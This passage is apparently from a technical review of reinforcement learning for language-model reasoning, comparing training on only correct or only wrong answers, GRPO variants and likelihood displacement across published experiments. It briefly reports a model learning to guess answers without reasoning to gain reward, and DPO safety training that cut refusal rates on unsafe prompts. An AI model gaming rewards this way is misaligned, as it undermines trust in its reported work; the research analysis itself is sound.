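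A follow-up, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), proved that the natural policy gradient does converge to the best action if the baseline is the policy's expected reward and the learning rate is suitably controlled. The baseline makes the updates less aggressive, which stops the probability of the best action from vanishing. Lower variance can't explain the convergence, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline.

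Chung and colleagues' results apply only partly to RLVR. The failures they describe occur because a low baseline gives a *worse* action a positive advantage, whereas PSR gives wrong answers zero weight and so never directly rewards them. PSR can still commit the model to one correct answer at the expense of another, but these theorems do not show that it would commit the model to a wrong one.

### What breaks the equality in real runs

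The equality assumes that each update uses fresh samples, averages over all of them and moves the parameters exactly along the gradient. Training code usually violates these assumptions in several ways, and most of the consequences can be derived from the formulas.

If the code averages only over the answers it keeps, PSR and NSR take steps of different lengths. In the three-answer example, the average is (+0.47, +0.23, −0.70) over correct answers and (+0.20, +0.10, −0.30) over wrong answers. Both steps point in the same direction, but the PSR step is 2.3 times as long. When the model solves most prompts, NSR takes the longer step.

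NSR also trains on groups with no correct answer, which GRPO skips. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time and each group has eight samples, 70% of the wrong answers (0.95⁷) come from such groups, so most of NSR's updates on prompts this hard come from samples that GRPO doesn't use.

The original GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. Each answer's weight then depends on its length as well as its reward, so the baseline no longer cancels and the direction of the average update can change.

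Taking several updates per batch creates another difference, because the model moves away from the policy that generated the answers. Suppose the answers were sampled with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, but the model's probabilities are now 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Without a correction, the expected logit changes are (+0.08, +0.04, −0.12) for PSR and (+0.28, +0.14, −0.42) for NSR. Subtracting the NSR changes from the PSR changes gives (−0.2, −0.1, +0.3), which is the old probabilities minus the new ones, so PSR includes a pull back towards the older policy.

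Some methods use this pull deliberately. AsymRE, a variant of REINFORCE, sets its baseline below the group's mean reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to adding a term that imitates the older policy's answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that the baseline can't be chosen freely in off-policy methods with a KL penalty, and interprets AsymRE's lower baseline as a form of pessimism about the reward.

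Weighting each sample by its importance ratio removes the pull, and both methods give (+0.16, +0.08, −0.24) again. Clipping then reintroduces a difference, because it limits probability increases for correct answers and decreases for wrong ones, so PSR and NSR lose different updates. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping leaves their analysis qualitatively unchanged because it preserves the direction of each update. The remaining updates do keep their direction, but removing the others can change the average. In their experiments, they sampled 1,024 prompts at a time, updated in mini-batches of 256 and clipped at 0.2. They also used a KL penalty for GRPO but not for PSR or NSR, so their comparison with GRPO does not isolate the effect of the updates' sign.

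The effect also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients, so the step depends on noise. If the three logits were the parameters and each update used one sample, Adam's long-run average step would be proportional to (+0.39, +0.24, −0.55) under PSR and (+0.84, +0.84, −0.84) under NSR. NSR would then raise A and B equally, even though A is twice as likely. With very large batches, the steps under both methods would approach (+1, +1, −1).

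### Tests of the argument

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) contains the closest test of the equality. It replaced GRPO's mean baseline with a constant of 0 or 1, removed the division by answer length and made exactly one update per batch of 64 prompts. On science questions, with either 8 or 1,024 training problems, both versions reached about the same pass@1 as standard GRPO. The derivation predicts this result when most of the complications are absent. But the comparison used pass@1, which might not fall even if PSR reduced variety by concentrating probability on one correct answer.

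The balance of positive and negative updates also matters under ordinary training conditions. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) multiplied the advantages of either correct or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 while training Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Larger positive advantages made the training reward rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened the answers. Larger negative advantages had the opposite effects. Doubling the positive advantages had about the same effect as halving the negative ones, so the ratio mattered more than the absolute size. An adaptive optimiser would produce this pattern, because it largely cancels any factor shared by all the gradients. Validation performance was best when positive advantages had half their usual weight relative to negative ones.

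In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems, keeping GRPO's positive updates fixed and rescaling the negative ones. Weaker negative updates made entropy collapse faster. Stronger ones kept entropy high and sped up early learning, but the reward eventually declined and pass@100 fell.

In the runs with stronger negative updates, the weight changes became concentrated in the output layer and largely followed a single direction. Decugis and colleagues trace this to the variety of wrong programs, whose internal representations in the model resembled one another less than those of correct programs did. When the updates from many dissimilar failures are added together, their individual contributions tend to cancel, leaving mainly a shared push against certain tokens. A three-answer example with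 separate logits can't show this effect because it has no shared representations.

Both sets of experiments used clipped objectives. They show that the balance affects training, but they do not separate the effect of random sampling from the effects of clipping or the optimiser.

### Quantile Advantage Estimation

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* that GRPO's mean baseline causes both entropy collapse and its opposite, entropy explosion, in which the model's output becomes too random for training to make progress. They say a few successes can raise the group's mean reward and give otherwise reasonable answers negative advantages.

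Wu and colleagues' evidence for entropy explosion comes from training Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit to prevent collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it remained high and unstable while pass@1 levelled off. When they separated the answers by the sign of their advantage, those with negative advantages accounted for most of the growth in entropy.

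Quantile Advantage Estimation (QAE) replaces the mean with a quantile of the group's rewards, set by a parameter K. For rewards of 1 and 0, this makes the baseline a switch. It is 0 if the share of correct answers is at most 1 − K, and 1 if the share is higher. QAE therefore uses PSR on hard prompts and NSR on easy ones. With K = 0.4 and eight answers, the advantages are:

| Correct answers | GRPO, if correct | GRPO, if wrong | QAE, if correct | QAE, if wrong |
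|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +2.31 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.31 |

About 80% of the answers in Wu and colleagues' runs received an advantage of zero. On the 2024 AIME, adding QAE to DAPO raised pass@1 from 39.7% to 48.2% but hardly changed pass@16, which went from 71.2% to 71.6%. When they added QAE to KL-Cov, an entropy-control method from Cui and colleagues, pass@1 on the same test stayed almost the same, at 44.9% before and 44.7% after, while pass@16 rose from 73.0% to 77.1%.

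The theoretical explanation is weaker than these results. Wu and colleagues give a proof that, among baselines from 0 to 1, the quantile baseline produces the smallest one-step change in entropy on hard prompts and the largest on easy ones. The proof assumes that an answer's logit changes by its probability times r − b. In the three-answer example, the logit changes would then be (+0.2, +0.1, 0) for a baseline of 0 and (0, 0, −0.7) for a baseline of 1. But this assumption omits the effect of sampling one answer on the logits of the others. Including that effect gives (+0.14, +0.07, −0.21) for both baselines, so the expected change in entropy is the same to first order.

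The benefit must therefore come from something the proof leaves out, such as sampling noise, clipping or how much weight each prompt receives. Wu and colleagues' ablation suggests that clipping contributes. With DAPO's upper clipping limit of 0.28, removing only the negative updates on hard prompts worked nearly as well as full QAE. With a limit of 0.20, removing the positive updates on easy prompts mattered more.

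## Experiments that train only on wrong answers

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues trained a language model only on its own wrong answers to mathematics problems. It became about as accurate as models trained with PPO or GRPO, and its answers kept more of their original variety. Later studies found similar benefits in some settings, but the method did not help on logic puzzles that the model could rarely solve, and it damaged some models.

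### The original experiment

Zhu and colleagues compared five methods for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The methods were PPO, GRPO, PSR, NSR, and a mixture called Weighted-REINFORCE. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. PSR and NSR each used only some of these answers, so they trained on fewer samples per batch than PPO and GRPO.

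To measure pass@k, each trained model wrote 256 answers to every test problem. The results, in per cent, were:

| Method | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
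| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, NSR raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO's 13.1, and matched the base model's pass@256. PSR raised pass@1 by 10.9 points but left 8.8% of problems unsolved after 256 attempts, compared with 3.1% for the base model. PSR was already behind the base model at four attempts per problem. On AMC23, a third set of competition questions, the base model and NSR both reached 100% pass@256, while GRPO reached 97.5% and PSR 92.5%.

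The gap between NSR and GRPO is much smaller than the gap between NSR and PSR. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, NSR solved one more than GRPO with 256 attempts per problem. GRPO also had a KL penalty that NSR lacked. The experiment is therefore better evidence that PSR harms coverage than that NSR beats GRPO.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy on held-out problems. It fell quickly under PSR and stayed close to the base model's level under NSR, with PPO and GRPO in between. On MATH, PSR also had the lowest pass@256 of the four methods, and NSR had the highest. However, this relationship between entropy and pass@k may not hold generally. Decugis and colleagues compared many ways of weighting answers on programming problems and found no correlation between entropy and pass@100.

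The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in non-thinking mode, knowing that it could do better in thinking mode. NSR raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% the original model achieved in thinking mode. PSR brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

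Zhu and colleagues say PSR failed because it reinforces whatever the model already does most often. Answer length may also have contributed. Thinking mode is distinguished by long answers, and Tang and colleagues later found, with other models, that PSR shortens answers and NSR lengthens them.

### Testing the three explanations

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons why NSR improves a model without erasing its prior knowledge. Penalties on high-probability tokens are small, the lost probability goes to alternatives that were already fairly probable under the model, and updates stop once the model stops making mistakes.

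They derive these reasons from a formula that differentiates a token's probability p instead of its logarithm, and so has an extra factor of p. The table compares how far the two formulas lower the logit of a penalised token:

| Probability of the penalised token | Zhu and colleagues' formula, p(1 − p) | Log-probability gradient, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
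| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The middle column is the push from one sample multiplied by how often the model draws the token. It describes the average contribution of that token's own samples, but it badly understates the push from a single sample of a rare token. The error affects only the analysis, because Zhu and colleagues' training loss contains the importance ratio.

The first explanation still holds after this correction, because a token with a probability of 0.99 receives a tiny push under either formula. Wrong solutions contain many such tokens, including ordinary grammar and routine algebra, and one penalty hardly affects them. But PSR's updates contain the same factor of 1 − p, so that factor can't explain why the two methods differ.

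The protection also weakens if a token's probability falls. At 0.90, the push is ten times as large as at 0.99.

For the second explanation, Zhu and colleagues compare NSR with an entropy bonus, a term in the loss that rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities. In the earlier five-token example, with probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, penalising the 0.60 token raises the other logits by 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, in units of the step size. These increases follow the model's ranking of the tokens. An entropy bonus raises the same logits by 0.08, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.04, so the logit of the 0.10 token rises more than that of the 0.25 token.

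This comparison holds under both formulas, but it is about logits, not probabilities. When the penalised token isn't the most likely one, the squeezing effect can raise only the top token's probability. The explanation also implies that NSR should work poorly when the model's existing preferences are poor, because NSR has nothing else to guide it.

The third explanation distinguishes NSR only from PSR, because GRPO also stops updating once the model always solves a problem. On a problem that the model never solves, NSR keeps penalizing each new failure, with no correct answer to indicate a better direction.

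In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether those updates are useful. Their method, NOPO, multiplies the penalties in each group by the share of answers that passed the check, so a group with no passes has no effect. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems and measured average pass@16 on three other programming benchmarks. The average was 32.8% for the base model, 38.7% for NSR and 41.4% for NOPO.

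NOPO also weakens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls below its original level. Without the group weighting, this feature did not help, and that version scored 38.5%. The group weighting therefore accounts for the improvement. It removes the penalties on groups with no passes and reduces them on all other hard problems, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Weighted-REINFORCE

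Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably when NSR training continues for hundreds of steps. They did not see the same decline with their alternative, Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives wrong answers a weight of −1 and correct answers a weight of +0.1.

These weights are 1.1 times those of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and a constant baseline of 0.91, so the expected update points in the same direction as NSR's. The small positive weight does change the individual updates, and correct answers now directly push up the probability of the tokens they share with wrong ones.

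On MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE had the best or joint best score for every k up to 64. On AIME 2025, it did so for every k except 1, where PSR scored higher. It beat NSR by only 0.9 points of pass@1 on MATH and by one problem at 256 attempts on AIME. On AMC23, its pass@256 was 97.5%, below NSR's 100%. The paper reports results only for a positive weight of 0.1, so it doesn't show whether another value would work better.

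Tang and colleagues later compared Weighted-REINFORCE with DAPO on three models and five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Weighted-REINFORCE had higher average accuracy, by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 1.2 for Qwen3-8B-Base and 0.8 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They chose each method's best checkpoint using the same five benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

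Their own experiments favoured halving the positive advantages, which isn't directly comparable to cutting the positive weight to a tenth in Weighted-REINFORCE. GRPO's positive and negative weights always balance within a group, so halving the positive side gives a positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5. In Weighted-REINFORCE, the ratio depends on the share of answers that are correct. If the model solves a problem 75% of the time, the positive weights average 0.075 per answer and the negative ones 0.25, a ratio of 0.3.

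### Tasks that the base model can rarely solve

MATH is a favourable test for NSR because the base model already solves nearly every problem given enough attempts. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks of varying difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on one dataset of mathematics problems and one of synthetic logic puzzles. They used DAPO as the full method, masked out the correct answers for NSR and the wrong ones for PSR, and left the other settings unchanged.

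| Model and test | Base model | PSR | NSR | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 24.8 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

On the logic puzzles, NSR made no progress with either model, even though Qwen's entropy stayed high throughout training. PSR made substantial progress. DAPO, which trains on both correct and wrong answers, scored far higher than PSR, so wrong answers were still useful alongside correct ones.

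This result is compatible with PSR and NSR having the same expected update. If the model solves a puzzle 1.5% of the time, PSR estimates that update from 1.5% of the answers and NSR from the other 98.5%. If individual answers produce gradients of similar length, the variance of NSR's estimate is larger by a factor of 0.985/0.015, or about 66, so its random error is about eight times as large. A wrong answer to a hard puzzle is less informative than a correct one because it rules out only one of many ways to fail, without identifying anything that works.

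The implementation may also have hurt NSR's results. If masking left DAPO's standardised advantages in place, groups with no correct answer contributed nothing to training, whereas they do contribute in Zhu and colleagues' version of NSR. However, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that training on those groups wouldn't have helped much.

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that NSR works when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k. The logic puzzle results fit this conclusion well, but the Llama mathematics results are a weaker fit. The researchers class mathematics as a weak area for Llama, yet NSR slightly outperformed PSR on MATH500. The differences there are small, and even DAPO gained only 6.1 points.

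They also checked whether the models had already been trained on the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest exactly 21% of the time, and Llama 4% of the time. Prior exposure could make it easier for training to bring out correct answers that a Qwen model has already learned. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that familiarity with a task matters more than leaked questions, because other unusual training methods also worked on puzzles that neither model appeared to have memorised.

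### Damage from using only one kind of answer

Tang and colleagues found problems even on mathematics. They trained three models for 300 steps on a set of competition problems, with PSR, NSR and DAPO, and the outcome depended heavily on the model:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under both PSR and NSR, though less than under DAPO. NSR's pass@32 was about the same as DAPO's.
- With Qwen3-8B-Base, PSR's reward dropped sharply before recovering, as the model learned to guess answers without showing any reasoning. Under NSR, the reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model began to produce garbled text.
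- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse under either PSR or NSR. It improved consistently only under DAPO.

The garbled text is hard to reconcile with the claim that NSR protects basic language ability. Each update pushes a confident token only slightly, so a single update does little harm, but a long run of them evidently can. Xu and colleagues had a related problem when training on programming and logic tasks. They warn that long runs dominated by penalties can make entropy grow out of control, and they evaluated the last checkpoint saved before this happened.

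Some of the instability may come from the training software. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on negative samples widens this gap, and giving those samples more weight widens it further. They also made 16 updates from each batch of answers, compared with four in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, so their later updates relied on more outdated samples. They did not test how much the additional updates contributed to the instability.

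Tang and colleagues split the generated answers into short sequences of words to compare what models learn from each method. PSR produced the largest share of sequences that had appeared in earlier correct answers. NSR produced the largest share that had never appeared before, which they interpret as discovery of new reasoning. But garbled text also produces new sequences, so the measure doesn't show how many of them were useful.

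### Plausible and obvious mistakes

NSR gives an arithmetic slip at the end of a good solution the same penalty as complete nonsense. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated whether some mistakes are more useful for training than others. They trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. Its reward was highest when the final answer was wrong, the format was correct, a reward model scored the solution highly, and a second judge rated the reasoning as coherent.

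Di and colleagues then used these solutions as the rejected answers in DPO. The preferred answers were correct ones written by the model they were training, which had already gone through GRPO. For comparison, they ran DPO with ordinary wrong answers collected by sampling. These are the average scores over seven benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO only | GRPO, then DPO with ordinary mistakes | GRPO, then DPO with plausible mistakes |
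|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

(The averages printed in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

Plausible mistakes gave better results than ordinary ones on all three models, but the improvement over GRPO alone was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. For the 7B model, the paper reports an average improvement of 2.03%, which the scores in its main table don't support. The harm from ordinary mistakes was larger, especially for the 3B model.

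An automated classification of the errors suggests why. Ordinary wrong answers mostly contained faulty logic, while plausible ones more often applied a false fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent solution. Comparing a correct solution with a plausible mistake therefore isolates the error more precisely than comparing it with an ordinary wrong answer.

This is indirect evidence about NSR because DPO always includes a preferred answer and a separate model wrote the plausible mistakes. In on-policy training, the current model produces the mistakes.

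### When passing a check doesn't prove an answer correct

Training on failures has a clear advantage when tests can miss bugs, because a program that fails a test is wrong even though one that passes two or three may not be right. Xu and colleagues designed NOPO for such tests. In their measurements with Qwen3-4B on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, 21% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On another set, TACO, 65% were. GRPO and PSR reward these false successes, whereas NSR ignores them.

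They trained Qwen3-4B using only the public tests and then evaluated it with more complete ones. On 239 CodeContests problems, the results were:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.0 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 66.9 |

GRPO did much better with one attempt but worse than the base model with 512. The two methods that rely mainly on penalties did worse with one attempt but better than the base model with 512, and Weighted-REINFORCE had a lower pass@1 than the base model. This trade-off is much larger than on MATH, where Weighted-REINFORCE matched the best pass@1.

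With 512 attempts per problem, the model trained with NOPO solved 40 problems that the base model did not, and failed on only two that the base model solved. Xu and colleagues describe this as a genuine expansion of the model's abilities. But they trained and evaluated on the same problems, and the base model might have solved some of the 40 with more attempts. Their results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Models trained on CodeContests were tested on three other programming benchmarks, where average pass@16 was 29.5% for NOPO, 27.7% for Weighted-REINFORCE and 23.3% for GRPO, compared with 23.7% for the base model.

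The approach needs a check that catches a reasonable share of mistakes. On OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics problems, the model checked its own answers and flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. NOPO's pass@16 was 0.9 points higher than GRPO's with the 4B model and 0.5 points lower with the 8B model.

### Changing the balance during training

If penalties preserve variety but become harmful in long runs, the best balance may change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest trying NSR as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. Decugis and colleagues recommend the opposite order, starting with balanced updates and increasing the penalties later.

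Their reason is that weight changes were concentrated when penalties dominated. In those runs, up to 90% of the change was in the model's output layer, and 78% to 96% of that layer's change lay along a single direction. With balanced updates, less than 10% of the change was in the output layer, and about 61% of that layer's change lay along one direction. A model that has changed along one direction early may struggle to learn anything more complicated.

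The FADE method measures entropy during training and compares it with a target, which worked best when set to half the initial entropy. While entropy is above the target, positive and negative updates have equal weight. As entropy falls below the target, FADE increases the weight of negative updates, up to 3.3 times the normal value. FADE also gives hard problems extra weight at first, and removes that extra weight by the time the model solves about 60% of its training problems.

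On competitive programming, FADE reached its best pass@1 score earlier than the best fixed weighting did, by 20,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,000 steps for a 32-billion-parameter model. Entropy collapsed without the adjustable penalties. Raising the entropy target made FADE increase the penalties sooner, and the weight changes again became concentrated. With a target of 0.5, 54% of the output layer's change lay along one direction after 33,000 steps, compared with 91% after 30,000 steps with a target of 1.3.

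These experiments support delaying the heavier penalties, but they don't directly test Zhu and colleagues' suggestion. FADE always trains on correct answers too, and a short warm-up with NSR might end before the weight changes become a problem.

### Training only on correct answers

*Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) proposes the reverse of NSR. Its method, Positive-Only Policy Optimization (POPO), trains only on correct answers and normalises their weights over the set of those answers. To keep training stable, it adds an entropy penalty and a term that keeps the model's internal representations close to those of a slowly updated average of its recent versions.

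The paper argues that POPO doesn't need explicit penalties because an implicit negative gradient remains. Raising the probability of a correct answer lowers the total probability of all other answers, including wrong ones. But this implicit penalty also applies to correct answers that the model didn't sample, as in the earlier three-answer example.

The logic-puzzle results suggest that positive-only training is most promising where successes are rare. Its main danger is that it rewards correct guesses as much as correct reasoning, as happened with Qwen3-8B-Base under PSR. POPO's stabilising terms limit how quickly the model changes, but they don't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution.

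## How an update reaches responses that were never sampled

An update based on a few sampled answers also changes the probability of answers the model didn't give. At the sampled positions, softmax redistributes probability among the alternative tokens. The update also alters weights that the model uses for all text, so token probabilities shift in other answers and for other prompts. The model then draws its next answers from the changed distribution, which limits what the next update can reward or penalise.

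An answer with a probability of 5% appears at least once in a group of eight samples 34% of the time. If updates on other answers reduce its probability to 2%, it appears in only 15% of groups. If the answer is correct, training then has fewer chances to reward it.

### How shared weights spread an update

Before the last step of a language model, the network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. The last step multiplies h by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the logit of token i is the inner product W_i · h. Every position in every answer uses the same W, so an update to W from one sampled answer can also change the logits in answers that were never sampled.

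Suppose the model samples token y′ at a position with embedding h′ and next-token probabilities p′. With a again standing for the learning rate times the advantage, the update to W is

ΔW = a (e_y′ − p′) h′ᵀ

At another position, with embedding h, the logits change by

Δz = ΔW h = a (h · h′)(e_y′ − p′)

This is the same change in logits as before, scaled by how similar the two embeddings are. If the other position has probabilities p, the log-probability of a token y there changes by

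Δ log p_y ≈ a · (h · h′) · (e_y − p) · (e_y′ − p′)

The vector e_y − p is the prediction error, the difference between the token that appears in the answer and the model's prediction. The effect of one token on another is therefore the product of the advantage, the similarity of the embeddings, and the similarity of the prediction errors. The effect of one whole answer on another is the sum of these products over every pair of positions.

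The similarity of the errors equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ, minus p_y′ and p′_y, plus Σ_i p_i p′_i. As an example, suppose both positions have the five probabilities used earlier (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01) and h · h′ = 1. A penalty with a = −1 at one position has these effects at the other:

| Penalised token | Token in the other answer | Similarity of errors | Change in the other token's log-probability |
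|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | the same token | +0.93 | −0.93 |
| 0.60 | the same token | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | +0.17 | −0.17 |

When both answers contain the same token, the penalty lowers that token's probability in both, but when their tokens differ, penalising one can raise the probability of the other. The last row shows the squeezing effect at a position the model never sampled.

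Whether an update raises or lowers the probability of another response depends mainly on the prediction errors, because the embeddings rarely reverse the sign of the effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that over 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on a common preference dataset.

In a real network, different texts also share all the layers below W. To first order, the exact effect is the inner product of the full gradients of the two log-probabilities, which takes a lot of compute to calculate for every pair of tokens. Most of the theory instead treats each embedding as a separate trainable parameter, so that two different texts affect each other only through W. Ren notes that this simplification suits fine-tuning in which the network's internal features stay fairly stable, and is less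 certain when they change substantially.

### Likelihood displacement in preference training

Razin and colleagues studied DPO, not policy gradients. They use the term likelihood displacement for cases in which the preferred answer becomes less likely even though the training loss falls. Earlier researchers had attributed this to limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets, so Razin and colleagues removed these complications by testing a single prompt with one-token answers.

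Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO after a round of supervised training on the preferred replies. Each run used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Some of this probability went to "No" with a space in front, which is harmless, but "Yes" was also among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

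The squeezing effect cannot explain these results. If only W changes, the terms in p cancel, as they did earlier for two answers with opposite advantages at the same position. The preferred token's log-probability then changes in proportion to 1 − p(preferred) + p(rejected), which is never negative. Razin and colleagues raise this objection to Ren and Sutherland's suggestion that squeezing causes likelihood displacement.

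Their own explanation is that training also changes the embedding h. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_rejected, which changes the logit of every token whose row of W has a component in that direction. Suppose each row has only two numbers, one for how well the word works as a reply and one for how negative it is. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (1, 2) and "Yes" (1, −1). Preferring "No" over "Never" then moves h by (0, −1), which changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. The change in W still pushes "No" up, so "No" becomes less likely only if the change in h has a larger effect.

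Ren replies that this cancellation weakens once the two answers diverge, so squeezing can build up over the later tokens and over the rejected answers to thousands of other prompts. Squeezing can't explain the one-token experiments, but both mechanisms could contribute when the answers are long. The experiments do not show how much each contributes.

Razin and colleagues also derived how training on one prompt affects another. A prompt's preferred token can lose probability if it is the rejected token for another prompt. It can also lose probability when the other prompt's pair contains neither that token nor anything contradictory, because training raises the probability of the other pair's preferred token on the first prompt too.

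### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

For longer answers, the theory predicts that the preferred answer loses more probability when its embeddings resemble those of the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (Σ h⁺) · (Σ h⁻) − |Σ h⁺|²

The first sum runs over the positions of the preferred answer and the second over those of the rejected answer. The score leaves out the similarity of the prediction errors because Razin and colleagues found it was mostly positive in their data.

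Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a dataset by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The groups with higher scores always produced a larger drop in the preferred answers' log-probability, and the groups with the lowest scores produced a rise. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the drops. But since nearly all the inner products are positive, a long rejected answer tends to have a high score whatever it contains, so they corrected for length when they used the score to filter data.

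They applied the filter to safety training. For each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, although the training aimed only at refusal.

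In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training penalised one acceptable refusal in favour of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also raised refusal rates, but by less. The filter worked when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more.

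### What carries over to on-policy training

The formula for shared weights applies unchanged to policy gradients. The refusal experiment also shows that displacement can occur when the model writes its own training answers. But the pairs in that experiment stayed fixed once the answers were written. If the model became more likely to comply with an unsafe prompt, its new responses never entered the data, so training couldn't penalise them. RLVR would eventually sample such responses and penalise them.

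On-policy sampling also limits the harm that penalties can do on average. Let P again be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly. As shown earlier, the average gradient of log π(y) is ∇P / P over correct answers and −∇P / (1 − P) over wrong ones. If one correct and one wrong answer come from the current model at random, the average inner product of their gradients is therefore

−|∇P|² / (P(1 − P))

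This is never positive, so a small, plain gradient step that penalises a random wrong answer will, on average, raise the log-probability of a random correct answer to the same prompt or leave it unchanged. The penalty can still lower the probability of particular correct answers, especially ones that closely resemble the wrong answer. The argument doesn't cover answers to other prompts, or preference pairs from a fixed dataset.

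### Measuring displacement in GRPO

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GRPO has the same problem as DPO. The researchers used two small Qwen2.5 models on MATH problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and the researchers kept only the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original weights, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct answers. Ren reports that they enlarged the learning rate to make the changes easier to see, so the results show the direction and relative size of the effect rather than what happens in one normal training step.

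The correct answers to many questions barely became more likely, and some became less likely. Decreases were especially common with the DeepSeek model. Deng and colleagues call both a decrease and a negligible increase *lazy likelihood displacement*. When they set all negative advantages to zero, the likelihood of the correct answers usually rose much more, often several times as much.

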